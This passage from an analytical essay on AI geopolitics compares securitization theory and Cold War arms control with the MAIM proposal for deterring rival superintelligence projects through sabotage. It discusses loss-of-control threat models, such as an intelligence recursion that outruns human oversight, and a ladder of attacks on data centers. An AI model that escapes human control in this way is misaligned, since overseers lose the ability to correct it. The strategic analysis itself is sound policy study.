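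Sears's record includes cases where warnings of a threat to humanity at least partly succeeded: ozone, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. But the chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer had little military value, so no government gave up a weapon by banning them. Perhaps leaders choose the national story when a technology promises military power and the humanity story when it doesn't. If so, the military stakes would explain most of the outcomes, and a better story about AI would change less than Sears hoped. Biological weapons count against this explanation, since some states thought them militarily valuable, though Richard Nixon's government had decided that the United States could do without them. With ten cases that differ in so many ways, it is hard to separate the effect of the story from the effect of the stakes.

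Sears still had some hope for states. *Existential security* (2020) had proposed a security policy to protect humankind as a whole, which states and global institutions would carry out partly through mutual restraint. His theory of failure explains why they rarely carry out such a policy.

### Rendall on why dangerous technology stays

Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears. Rendall asks why states adopt an existentially dangerous technology and why they then fail to get rid of it. In the case of the atomic bomb, he finds two features that might recur with other technologies.

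When scientists first built the atomic bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. Many leading scientists and some politicians wanted international control, or even a world government. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armies, alliances and industries had organized around nuclear weapons, and removing them had become very hard. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control while its effects are still unclear and hard to change by the time they are known.

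The other feature is that nuclear weapons spread risk over time. Many people believe the weapons make major war less likely but far worse if it happens. If deterrence had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a figure invented for illustration, the risk would be about 4 percent over a president's four-year term and about 63 percent over a century. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the danger to later ones, so the gamble can look sensible every year and still be a terrible choice over the long run.

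Voters don't appear to reason so coldly. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought they had a sizable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed far away, and they saw nothing they could do about it.

Rendall is more cautious about AI, saying only that the same logic may apply. One objection is that the danger from superintelligence passes once people align it, whereas nuclear weapons stay dangerous for as long as they exist. Rendall answers that alignment may be long and messy, and that a solution might not last. Developers would then face a small risk with each new model and a large reward for accepting it. I would add that the benefits of AI could make the lock-in tighter. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is something many voters use at work, and they would notice if their government switched it off.

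This also weakens the optimists' hope that a serious incident will push governments to act. An incident might persuade everyone but come too late, if armies and companies already depended on the systems. Rendall's theory also doesn't require arguments about rivalry to overcome leaders' fear for humanity. Leaders could sincerely believe in the danger and still put off dealing with it year after year.

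### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

In 2024 Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, used Sears's theory to criticize Aschenbrenner's essay. By his count, the essay mentioned "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to everyone. Word counts are crude evidence, but Futerman also pointed to the fear that Aschenbrenner said kept him up at night, which was that China or another adversary would steal the model weights for an automated AI researcher.

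Aschenbrenner wanted the free world to prevail, not just the United States. Futerman granted that this made Aschenbrenner's position an inclusive universalism, since its supporters believe everyone would gain. But he argued that it would look much like plain national securitization in practice, as the Cold War often did.

Futerman's more serious charge was that the essay could help cause the race it described. Once officials believe that survival depends on being first, he argued, they will race even if the other side isn't racing. As precedents, he cited the missiles Americans built to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist, and the Manhattan Project, which continued after the Nazi bomb project had failed. He thought officials who saw a race would also drop alternatives such as a moratorium or a joint international project.

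He also found a difficulty in the plan to use a lead for safety work. To build the lead, the government has to convince itself and the public that any delay is a mortal danger, but it must then be convinced that a six-month delay is fine. The theory calls this change desecuritization, but Futerman saw no reason to expect that officials would manage it at the critical moment.

One of Aschenbrenner's defenders, who accepted much of the criticism, still thought that he sincerely considered China a greater danger than runaway AI improvement and wasn't using China to distract from the threat to humanity. Aschenbrenner also believed that alignment was solvable, perhaps within months, given enough of a lead. If he was right about both, his ranking of the threats follows. Futerman's theory can't show that he was wrong, because it describes what happens when people believe a story, whether or not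 the story is true.

Others defended the essay as a forecast. They argued that if superintelligence would matter enormously to armies, governments will treat it as a security question whoever writes about it, and that critics should say which predictions are false. That is a fair demand, but an accurate forecast can still influence what happens. Even if Chinese power is a real threat, a crash program to build superintelligence may be the wrong response. The dispute would be easier to settle if we knew whether China would race regardless of what Americans say. The evidence that it is already racing to superintelligence is thin (see the previous section).

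A practical reply was that if neither a pause nor a humanity-first story has a realistic chance, persuading national security officials may be the only way to get anything done. Futerman answered that national securitization had such a bad record that pessimism about the alternative didn't justify choosing it. He thought much useful work, such as technical standards and evaluations, could proceed as ordinary regulation. Ordinary regulation avoids many of the dangers of security politics, but it is an uncertain defense against a government that has already decided to race.

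One weakness in Futerman's argument was its use of Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure, which includes an inadequate response to the danger. Futerman wrote that national securitization was therefore dangerous "definitionally", and a critic objected that no one can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman conceded that he had worded the point poorly and that states might sometimes act effectively even where macrosecuritization fails, so the claim has to rest on the historical cases.

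### Who speaks for humanity?

A humanity-first story has its own dangers. In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson and Corry respond to Sears's 2020 proposal, which they admire as the first serious attempt to connect security theory with existential risk. They point out that "humanity" can't speak, so someone has to decide what threatens it and what it needs. They fear that a global security elite would decide, and that the interests of a few powerful states would pass for everyone's. States have often justified wars and interventions in the name of humanity or civilization, at times while excluding some people from both categories.

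Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk is a condition that might someday lead to harm. If governments apply emergency powers to risks, the emergency has no obvious end. Their example is Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which the possibility of a civilization-ending invention leads Bostrom to consider pervasive worldwide surveillance.

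Hobson and Corry's objection would apply to AI if a few governments announced that superintelligence endangers humanity, banned everyone else from approaching it, and kept their own programs. They would be pursuing a rivalry in the name of protecting humanity. Triolo's history of chip controls, in which a worry about misuse by anyone narrowed to China, suggests how this could happen without a plan. A useful check is whether the limits also bind the states that propose them. Hobson and Corry don't offer another way to handle a truly global danger, and they don't claim that Sears was wrong about the need. But their objection gives Beijing and many smaller countries reasonable grounds to ask who wrote the rules.

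Governments can also decline to tell a security story. Wæver discusses an Arctic case in which Denmark's foreign minister and others foresaw a possible contest over territory. In the Ilulissat Declaration of 2008, the coastal states agreed to settle their claims through international law and geology. Wæver accepts the term "pre-emptive desecuritization" for this, because the politicians acted before the issue had become a matter of survival. Rivalry between the states became less threatening, but their disputes with Indigenous peoples intensified. An AI version might consist of shared testing methods and incident reports, which engineers could discuss without anyone declaring an emergency.

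*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) predicts that countries could cooperate indefinitely on technical standards for commercial AI while remaining rivals over state systems built for military and intelligence work. Companies and regulators solve concrete problems together, Max argues, whereas the leaders behind state systems think about adversaries in the abstract. His precedent is trade and energy between the European Union and Russia, which carried on through years of political crisis. That precedent is mixed, because Europe cut most of its purchases of Russian gas after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Max himself says that the gas trade hadn't changed Moscow's strategic thinking. His arrangement also keeps the two threats apart instead of joining them. Governments may struggle to keep commercial and state systems separate, because armies also want the most capable commercial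 models.

### What the theory predicts

If Sears is right, a security story that combines both threats but puts rivalry first will keep its warnings about loss of control and lose the measures that follow from them, starting with those that cause the most delay. Safety measures that don't slow anyone down, such as protecting model weights, should survive. A combined story that puts humanity first needs leaders in both Washington and Beijing to rank the threats the same way, and it should be most fragile when the balance of power shifts, for example after a rival's surprise breakthrough. By Rendall's argument, a combined story may also become harder to act on as AI spreads through the economy, even if no one changes their mind about the danger.

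In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that national security and the survival of humanity are often intertwined in nuclear politics, because a nuclear catastrophe would destroy the nations that the weapons are supposed to protect. Nations have the same selfish motive for caution about AI. Even so, Lewis-Jones thinks the nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm because they need a stable sense of their own identity. He wants better relations between the great powers and a move toward common security, the doctrine that adversaries can be safe only together.

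The clearest evidence against Sears's theory would be a government that openly treats AI as a contest with China, accepts a limit that requires a real sacrifice because it fears loss of control, and keeps the limit after its lead shrinks. The theory would also be weakened if American and Chinese leaders both came to treat AI mainly as a threat to humanity and still did nothing. Rendall's explanation, or a simpler one about money, would then fit better. Either test is fair only if observers record which story prevails before they know the outcome. Otherwise, they could too easily conclude after any failure that the national story must have won.

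## Did Cold War rivals cooperate against shared dangers while still competing?

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against shared dangers for much of the Cold War while competing with each other. Between 1963 and 1987 they signed treaties on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, missile defenses and medium-range missiles. In the same years they took opposite sides in wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. People who hope Washington and Beijing could handle AGI the same way cite this record and sometimes the doctrine of common security.

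### The Palme Commission's idea

In 1980 Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden, founded the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues. Its 17 members included Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, a member of the Soviet Central Committee. *Policies for Common Security* (1985), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, credits the commission's 1982 report with introducing the term "common security" into the debate.

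The United Nations' *Sécurité collective* (1983) starts from the fact that nobody had an effective defense against nuclear missiles or was likely to have one soon. A country that added warheads remained as easy to destroy as before, while its rival took the new warheads as a sign of hostile intent and added its own. The Commission concluded that no country could make itself secure at another's expense. Palme told the UN General Assembly in June 1982 that political and ideological opponents "can survive only together" (*Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, 1982).

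The Commission did not expect the rivalry to end. It thought the ideologies were too far apart for any real rapprochement between East and West. It asked governments to keep their conflicts from turning into war or preparations for war, and to put peace ahead of asserting their ideology. It set out six principles:

1. Every nation has a legitimate right to security.
2. Nations may not settle their disputes by force, though they may defend themselves.
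3. Governments should show restraint.
4. Military superiority does not bring security.
5. Common security requires cuts in weapons and limits on new kinds.
6. Governments should keep arms talks separate from day-to-day politics.

Based on the fourth principle, the Commission recommended parity, meaning rough military equality rather than identical forces. It admitted that parity was partly a matter of perception. The Soviet Union led in land-based missiles and the United States in bombers, so who seemed ahead depended on which weapons one counted. Palme concluded that only negotiation between the two sides could define parity.

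In its sixth principle, the Commission opposed linkage, the practice of making arms talks depend on a rival's behavior elsewhere. Palme objected to treating negotiations as "rewards for an adversary's good behavior". This amounts to compartmentalization, keeping cooperation on one issue separate from competition on others. But the Commission also said that arms talks could not get far unless the two sides sought wider political compromises, so the separation it wanted was incomplete.

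Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening retaliation, so each side's safety rests on the other's fear. Palme's objection was that deterrence can't be made foolproof, and he wanted common security to replace it. Lewis-Jones, following the political theorist Thomas Doyle, contrasts "security with" an adversary and "security against" one. Collective security is different again. GDRC's *Promoting Security* describes it as a promise by members of a group not to use force against each other and to defend any member that an outsider attacks. NATO's mutual defense pledge has a similar logic. Common security starts with the adversary. (The French edition confuses matters by translating it as "sécurité collective".)

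Critics attacked the idea from both sides. Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who called arms control "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible", meaning that rivals hostile enough to need a treaty won't agree to one. Jonathan Schell, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, saw arms control as a flawed substitute that left deterrence in place. The Commission was open to Schell's criticism because it wanted to replace deterrence but mostly proposed steps that governments could take without abandoning it.

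Defenders of NATO had a more practical worry. The alliance relied on nuclear weapons to make up for what it saw as weaker conventional forces in Europe. Palme accepted the point and said the two sides would have to agree on rough conventional parity before they could remove those weapons. He complained that people discussing the Commission's proposals kept missing this condition.

### A plan that failed and a ban that worked

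Most of the famous agreements came before the Commission's doctrine. The first serious attempt at one was in June 1946, less than a year after the first atomic bomb, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead". Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. It would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked.

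Soviet leaders feared that they would have to admit foreign inspectors and give up their own bomb program while the Americans kept their bombs, at least for a time. They proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and working out controls later. Washington feared that this would mean disarming in return for a promise. During the talks, the Soviets continued the crash program Stalin had ordered in August 1945, and the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The American plan failed in the UN, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

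This case fits Sears's theory that great powers' fear of a rival outweighs their fear for humanity. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) suggests instead that warnings that humanity's time may run out clash with a system of sovereign states, which assumes the world will go on indefinitely. Officials therefore "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with. A simpler explanation is that one side had the bomb, the other didn't, and neither would make the first concession, a problem that describing the threat to humanity better would not have solved.

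By the late 1950s the danger was easier to see, because nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout, and scientists found strontium-90 in milk and in children's teeth. Each country's tests harmed its own citizens, whatever its rival did. The American and Soviet governments also wanted to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb, and John F. Kennedy worried especially about China. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened both Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev.

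Negotiators had been trying to ban all nuclear tests since 1958. They got stuck on underground explosions, which were sometimes hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Nikita Khrushchev, who thought inspectors would spy, offered no more than three. In July 1963 the two sides and Britain dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished it in under two weeks. Each side could detect the remaining kinds of test from outside the other's borders, so the Partial Test Ban needed no inspectors.

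American military leaders supported the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty on the condition that the United States keep testing vigorously underground. Both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but barely slowed the arms race.

### Limits on others, and a limit that one side ignored

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with a danger that came mainly from third countries. American officials expected many more nuclear states, and Soviet leaders most feared a West German bomb. In 1967, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops, the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Inspectors from the International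 Atomic Energy Agency check that the non-nuclear members don't divert material to weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require inspections in the nuclear powers, and the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled over the next two decades. Inspections were imperfect even where the treaty required them. Iraq hid a weapons program from the International Atomic Energy Agency until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Still, far fewer countries have the bomb than Kennedy expected. The treaty is probably the most successful of the Cold War agreements, and it is also the one most open to Hobson and Corry's complaint about powerful states that limit everyone else in humanity's name.

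Biological weapons are the hardest case to classify. Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in November 1969, before there was a treaty. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that cheap germ weapons would help weaker states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

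The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. Biopreparat, a network with civilian cover, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow kept denying the program until Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

Sears counted biological weapons among the cases where framing a danger as a threat to humanity had some success. The treaty's text supports this, and both governments signed it and most countries still accept it, but it is doubtful that the framing explains why they signed. Washington gave up weapons it thought it didn't need, and Moscow gave up nothing. The case shows that diplomats can agree on a threat to humanity while the people who build the weapons go on as before, and that a researcher who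 looks only at official statements would code it as a success.

### Missiles, defenses and inspectors

In 1972 the superpowers limited their main nuclear forces for the first time. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses. The fear was that a country with good defenses might think it could strike first and survive the reply, or that its rival would think so and build more missiles to get through. Under the treaty, the two governments in effect agreed to stay vulnerable to each other, with each side allowed two defensive sites and, from 1974, only one.

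Each side monitored the other with satellites, and both promised not to interfere with them. This affected what they could limit, because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The launcher freeze did not restrict putting several warheads on one missile, and both sides went on to add thousands of warheads. Ten years later, the Palme Commission put the world's nuclear stockpile at more than 40,000 weapons and complained that the Soviet-American buildup had continued despite SALT.

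In 1983, satellites also detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. Moscow denied the violation for years and admitted it in 1989. Satellites were less useful in disputes over what the treaty meant. The Reagan administration favored a "broad" reading so that it could test parts of its missile shield in space, but six former defense secretaries from both parties urged Reagan to keep to the strict reading, according to an article in The New York Review of Books.

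The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded by planning new missiles of its own, which Soviet leaders feared could reach their territory within minutes. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the NATO missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. According to Reason's *European Security Counsel*, this meant trading 572 planned American missiles for 692 existing Soviet ones, and the Soviets would still have led by 1,537 to 825 once aircraft and submarine missiles were counted. Moscow refused, the American missiles arrived in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out.

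Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted more than Reagan had first asked for. The treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors visited at short notice. Each country also stationed a team at the gate of one of the other's missile plants.

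The doctrine of common security probably gave Gorbachev some of his vocabulary, but it is harder to show that it was why he cooperated. The International Peace Bureau's *Common Security* (2022) cites Arbatov's memoir, in which he says that working on the Palme Commission changed his view of the world and that he then influenced Gorbachev. However, the Bureau campaigns for the doctrine, and memoirs tend to overstate their authors' influence. The historian David Holloway notes that earlier Soviet leaders already understood that nuclear weapons made caution necessary, and that the idea of mutual security wasn't new. Gorbachev's new premise was that basic human interests such as peace came before the interests of any class. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, accepts that fear of a nuclear disaster mattered, but gives at least as much weight to Gorbachev's personality and his plans for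 reform.

### What made agreement possible

Analysts have offered several conditions under which rivals cooperate. The table compares five of them across the cases.

| Case | Frightening crisis | Rough parity | Low military value | Checks | President whom hawks trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | No | No | No | Inspectors, which Moscow refused | No |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Yes, Cuba | No, United States far ahead | Partly, since underground tests continued | Detection from a distance | No |
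| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No | Not yet | Yes, for the superpowers | Inspectors in other countries | Partly, since Johnson signed and Nixon ratified |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Not relevant | Yes in Washington, no in Moscow | None | Yes |
| SALT and ABM Treaty, 1972 | No | Yes | Partly, since defenses worked badly | Satellites | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, 1983 | Yes | No | Inspectors on site | Yes |

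A crisis helped bring about the 1963 test ban, but negotiators had already worked on one for years, and the treaties of 1968 and 1972 followed no comparable scare. The effect of the 1983 crisis is less clear. Some Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack, and Reagan was shocked to learn how much they feared him, though historians disagree about how close the danger was. In both cases the agreement also depended on earlier technical work, so a crisis seems to prompt leaders to sign what experts have already prepared.

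Parity mattered most for limits on the size of arsenals. A country that is behind won't agree to a limit that keeps it behind, and one that is far ahead sees no reason to stop building. The United States and the Soviet Union could still ban atmospheric tests when the United States had many times more warheads, because the ban didn't limit the size of either arsenal.

Gray's explanation is roughly that the rivals gave up things of low military value, and it fits many of the agreements. Both sides gave up tests they could move underground and defenses that didn't work well, and the United States gave up biological weapons it didn't want. The INF Treaty is the best counterexample. In *The Fallacy of the INF Treaty*, the French philosopher Jean-Marie Benoist called the deployment of the American missiles one of NATO's greatest successes and claimed that the treaty had started the alliance's most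 severe crisis in years, which suggests he thought the missiles were valuable.

The superpowers could sign a treaty without good verification, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention, but verification determined which promises could be relied on. It also shaped what the treaties covered, and the 1963 test ban and the 1972 SALT I agreements limited only what each side could monitor. The INF Treaty went further because Gorbachev allowed inspectors whom Khrushchev would have refused. Verification therefore depended on political choices as well as technology.

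Presidents with a hawkish reputation found it easier to get arms control treaties through the Senate, which approved Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Jimmy Carter, whom hawks distrusted, signed SALT II in 1979 but never got it ratified, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a major reason. Kennedy had no such reputation, but he got his test ban treaty ratified by making concessions to the military in return for its support.

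Another article in The New York Review of Books, from 1989, argued that arms talks are a waste of time unless the leaders on both sides want the same goal. This is close to a truism, but it explains why the same missiles were non-negotiable in 1983 and negotiable in 1987. There are six cases and at least as many explanations, so nobody can confidently rank the conditions. But the successful agreements served each side's own interest without depending on goodwill, and none required a government to give up a weapon it thought would win the contest.

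### How AGI differs

That last point is the main problem for AGI, because many people think it would win the contest. The United States had the bomb alone for four years and gained no lasting dominance from it. By 1972 each side could destroy the other regardless of who struck first, so neither could expect much from a small lead. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage, governments would have to agree on limits before anyone had it, which looks more like 1946 than 1972. If the advantage would be smaller or would fade quickly, the later treaties are better precedents. In either case, the United States and China are more evenly matched today than the rivals were in 1946, since both have capable models and each has something to give up.

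Cold War arms treaties bound the governments that owned the nuclear weapons, but private companies build the most advanced AI. An AI agreement would bind those companies only through domestic law, so Washington would have to win a fight over regulation at home as well as reach a deal with Beijing. This may still be possible, since International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors regularly check reactors owned by private utilities, which accept the inspections as a condition of doing business.

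A limit on AGI would also delay medicines, profits and much else that people want, whereas a government that stopped making anthrax lost no tax revenue and annoyed no voters. The nearest parallel is nuclear power, but there the Non-Proliferation Treaty could draw a line between civilian and military use at a physical bottleneck, the enrichment of uranium and the separation of plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe see no such clear line in AI. In this respect AI resembles biology, where a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and where the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale.

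AI progress is also harder to observe than Cold War arsenals were. The Palme Commission struggled to define parity even between forces that satellites could count. Large data centers are visible, but an improvement in training methods may leave no outward sign. Timing is a further problem, because the INF talks took six years from opening to signature, while the estimated American lead in AI is less than a year.

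One difference between nuclear weapons and AI favors agreement. Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly because a rival may use them, but people could lose control of an AI system that their own country built. Fallout also fell on the country that ran the tests, and it led to the quickest success of the Cold War. But scientists could measure strontium in milk, and Palme's colleagues could travel to Hiroshima and talk to survivors. Governments have no equally undeniable evidence that they could lose control of AI for good.

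### The three tests

Fear of the rival and fear of nuclear war both shaped Cold War arms control. The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses, makes sense only for governments with both fears, because a country worried only about its rival would have wanted every missile defense it could build, and thousands of warheads would not have stayed aimed at the other side if nuclear war had been the only concern. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker example, since the superpowers would have wanted it anyway for their own advantage.

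When reducing a shared danger conflicted with competing, the rivals usually chose to compete. The test ban left out underground explosions, SALT left out multiple warheads, and Moscow kept developing biological weapons after promising to stop. The INF Treaty is the exception, and it comes closest to the evidence that would count against Sears. Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington and let foreign inspectors in. But Gorbachev was already trying to end the rivalry, so his choice is weaker evidence of what a government that intends to keep competing would do.

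Cold War crises disrupted arms control in some cases but not others, depending on how much leaders wanted an agreement. In May 1972 Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbors, endangering Soviet ships, and Leonid Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later to sign the SALT agreements. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had delayed the start of those talks by more than a year. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped the ratification of SALT II, although both sides broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

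The larger shock was the end of the balance that the treaties rested on. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when it worried more about missiles from smaller states. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, and American officials also complained that China had never been bound by it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Deudney blames the states that failed to maintain arms control, not arms control itself. That is fair to the treaties, but the third test is whether states will persist in it. The test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention are still in force, but none of them ever capped either superpower's nuclear arsenal.

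## Does deterrence by sabotage hold the two threats together?

The Cold War treaties mostly limited weapons that the superpowers already had. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for rivals to restrain each other before superintelligence exists. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Wang is now at Meta and warned about loss of control in November 2026. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. Because every state expects this, none should make the bid.

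### Two dangers, one response

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is watching. If the Americans keep control of the system, they could dominate China. If they lose control, the system endangers China along with everyone else. China has a reason to stop the project in both cases, so it doesn't have to work out which is more likely. The argument is the same with the countries reversed.

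Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, sets out the steps more clearly. It focuses on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces better AI systems. A state that managed this might turn a lead of months into an enormous one, and then build missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons that undo nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such power peacefully. A recursion is also a likely way for humans to lose control of AI, because AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human oversight.

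MAIM joins the two framings by making loss of control in another country's laboratory a foreign threat, which governments know how to treat as urgent. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that a runaway American system would be no better for China than American dominance. Sears thought great powers rarely act for humanity's sake, but MAIM doesn't require them to.

### From espionage to strikes on data centers

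Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack" and describe a ladder of increasingly severe ones. The table pairs each step with a difficulty that critics have raised, mostly in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that reflects only its author's views.

| Step | What a state would do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
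| Espionage | Learn what the rival is building and how far along it is | The rival suspects spies of stealing secrets to win the race |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run | Developers go back to an earlier saved version of the model |
| Overt cyberattack | Disable a data center's cooling or power supply | Operators shut machines down before the damage spreads |
| Physical strike | Hit data centers with missiles or drones | The attack misses some of the hardware and risks a war |
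| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets unrelated to AI | A dispute over AI becomes a general conflict |

Delaney's longer list includes assassinating leading researchers and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across the country. He considers the extreme steps much less likely than the mild ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they aren't advocating attacks and think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They present MAIM partly as a forecast of what frightened states will do anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja give three reasons why sabotage should be feasible. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a hostile state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money away from the race.

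The strategy also includes measures to keep sabotage from turning into war. Rivals would tell each other what might provoke an attack and what form it might take, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They would build big data centers far from cities and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. They would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which could show whether a data center housed a dangerous project or ran ordinary chatbots. Both sides would deliberately stay vulnerable, as under the treaty that limited missile defenses.

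### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence only works on actors with something to lose, so the second part of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards against using AI to make weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that every great power has an interest in this, as it did in keeping nuclear material from terrorists. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagrees because states sometimes use violent groups as deniable proxies. It argues that a government wants to disarm only the groups that threaten its own citizens or its hold on power.

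The third part is competitiveness. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own AI chips, because it depends on Taiwan for them and China might attack Taiwan. They also want it to attract skilled researchers, equip its armed forces with AI and drones, and write laws for AI agents. They recommend competing hard in almost every way except through a sudden bid for superintelligence.

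### Would a rival see it coming?

Each side needs a rough idea of how close the other is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons for doubt:

1. Counts of chips and data centers miss better algorithms, and DeepSeek's model took senior American officials by surprise.
2. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it.
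3. Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI at the same time.
4. Spying creates tension of its own, because an agency that knows enough to judge a project may know enough to copy it.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a dash to superintelligence and attack. In another, they fail to notice a new kind of model until it is too late. Each side also knows that the other might attack by mistake, which gives it a reason to attack first. In a RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr likewise warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence.

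Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, not from MAIM, and that the inspections and regular communication they propose would reduce them. They have a point, since a frightened government would have the same bad information without the doctrine. But the doctrine also gives officials a plan for acting on that information and gives the builder a reason to hide its progress.

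Inspections are also hard to secure. The MIRI essay calls the reasoning circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with ordinary espionage and grow into verification. That depends on how good the espionage is, and one country may be better at it than the other. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China for now, because American laboratories are poorly protected, while Chinese firms have close ties to a state that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. If he is right, the United States would know less about China's work than China knows about American work, and would be more likely to attack by mistake.

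### Where is the red line?

The MIRI essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, others must be able to detect the crossing, and both sides must know where the line is. Hendrycks has suggested a line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The essay objects that this line comes very late, possibly too late for anyone to respond. A state could also approach it in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Moving the line earlier doesn't solve the problem, since a model that is better at programming is generally better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

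Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also think a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of a Russian jet near NATO airspace, where nobody has specified exactly what would get it shot down, but the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

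Both examples involve an event everyone would recognize, such as a blackout or a plane on the wrong side of a border. A laboratory that hands its research to AI one task at a time may never produce one.

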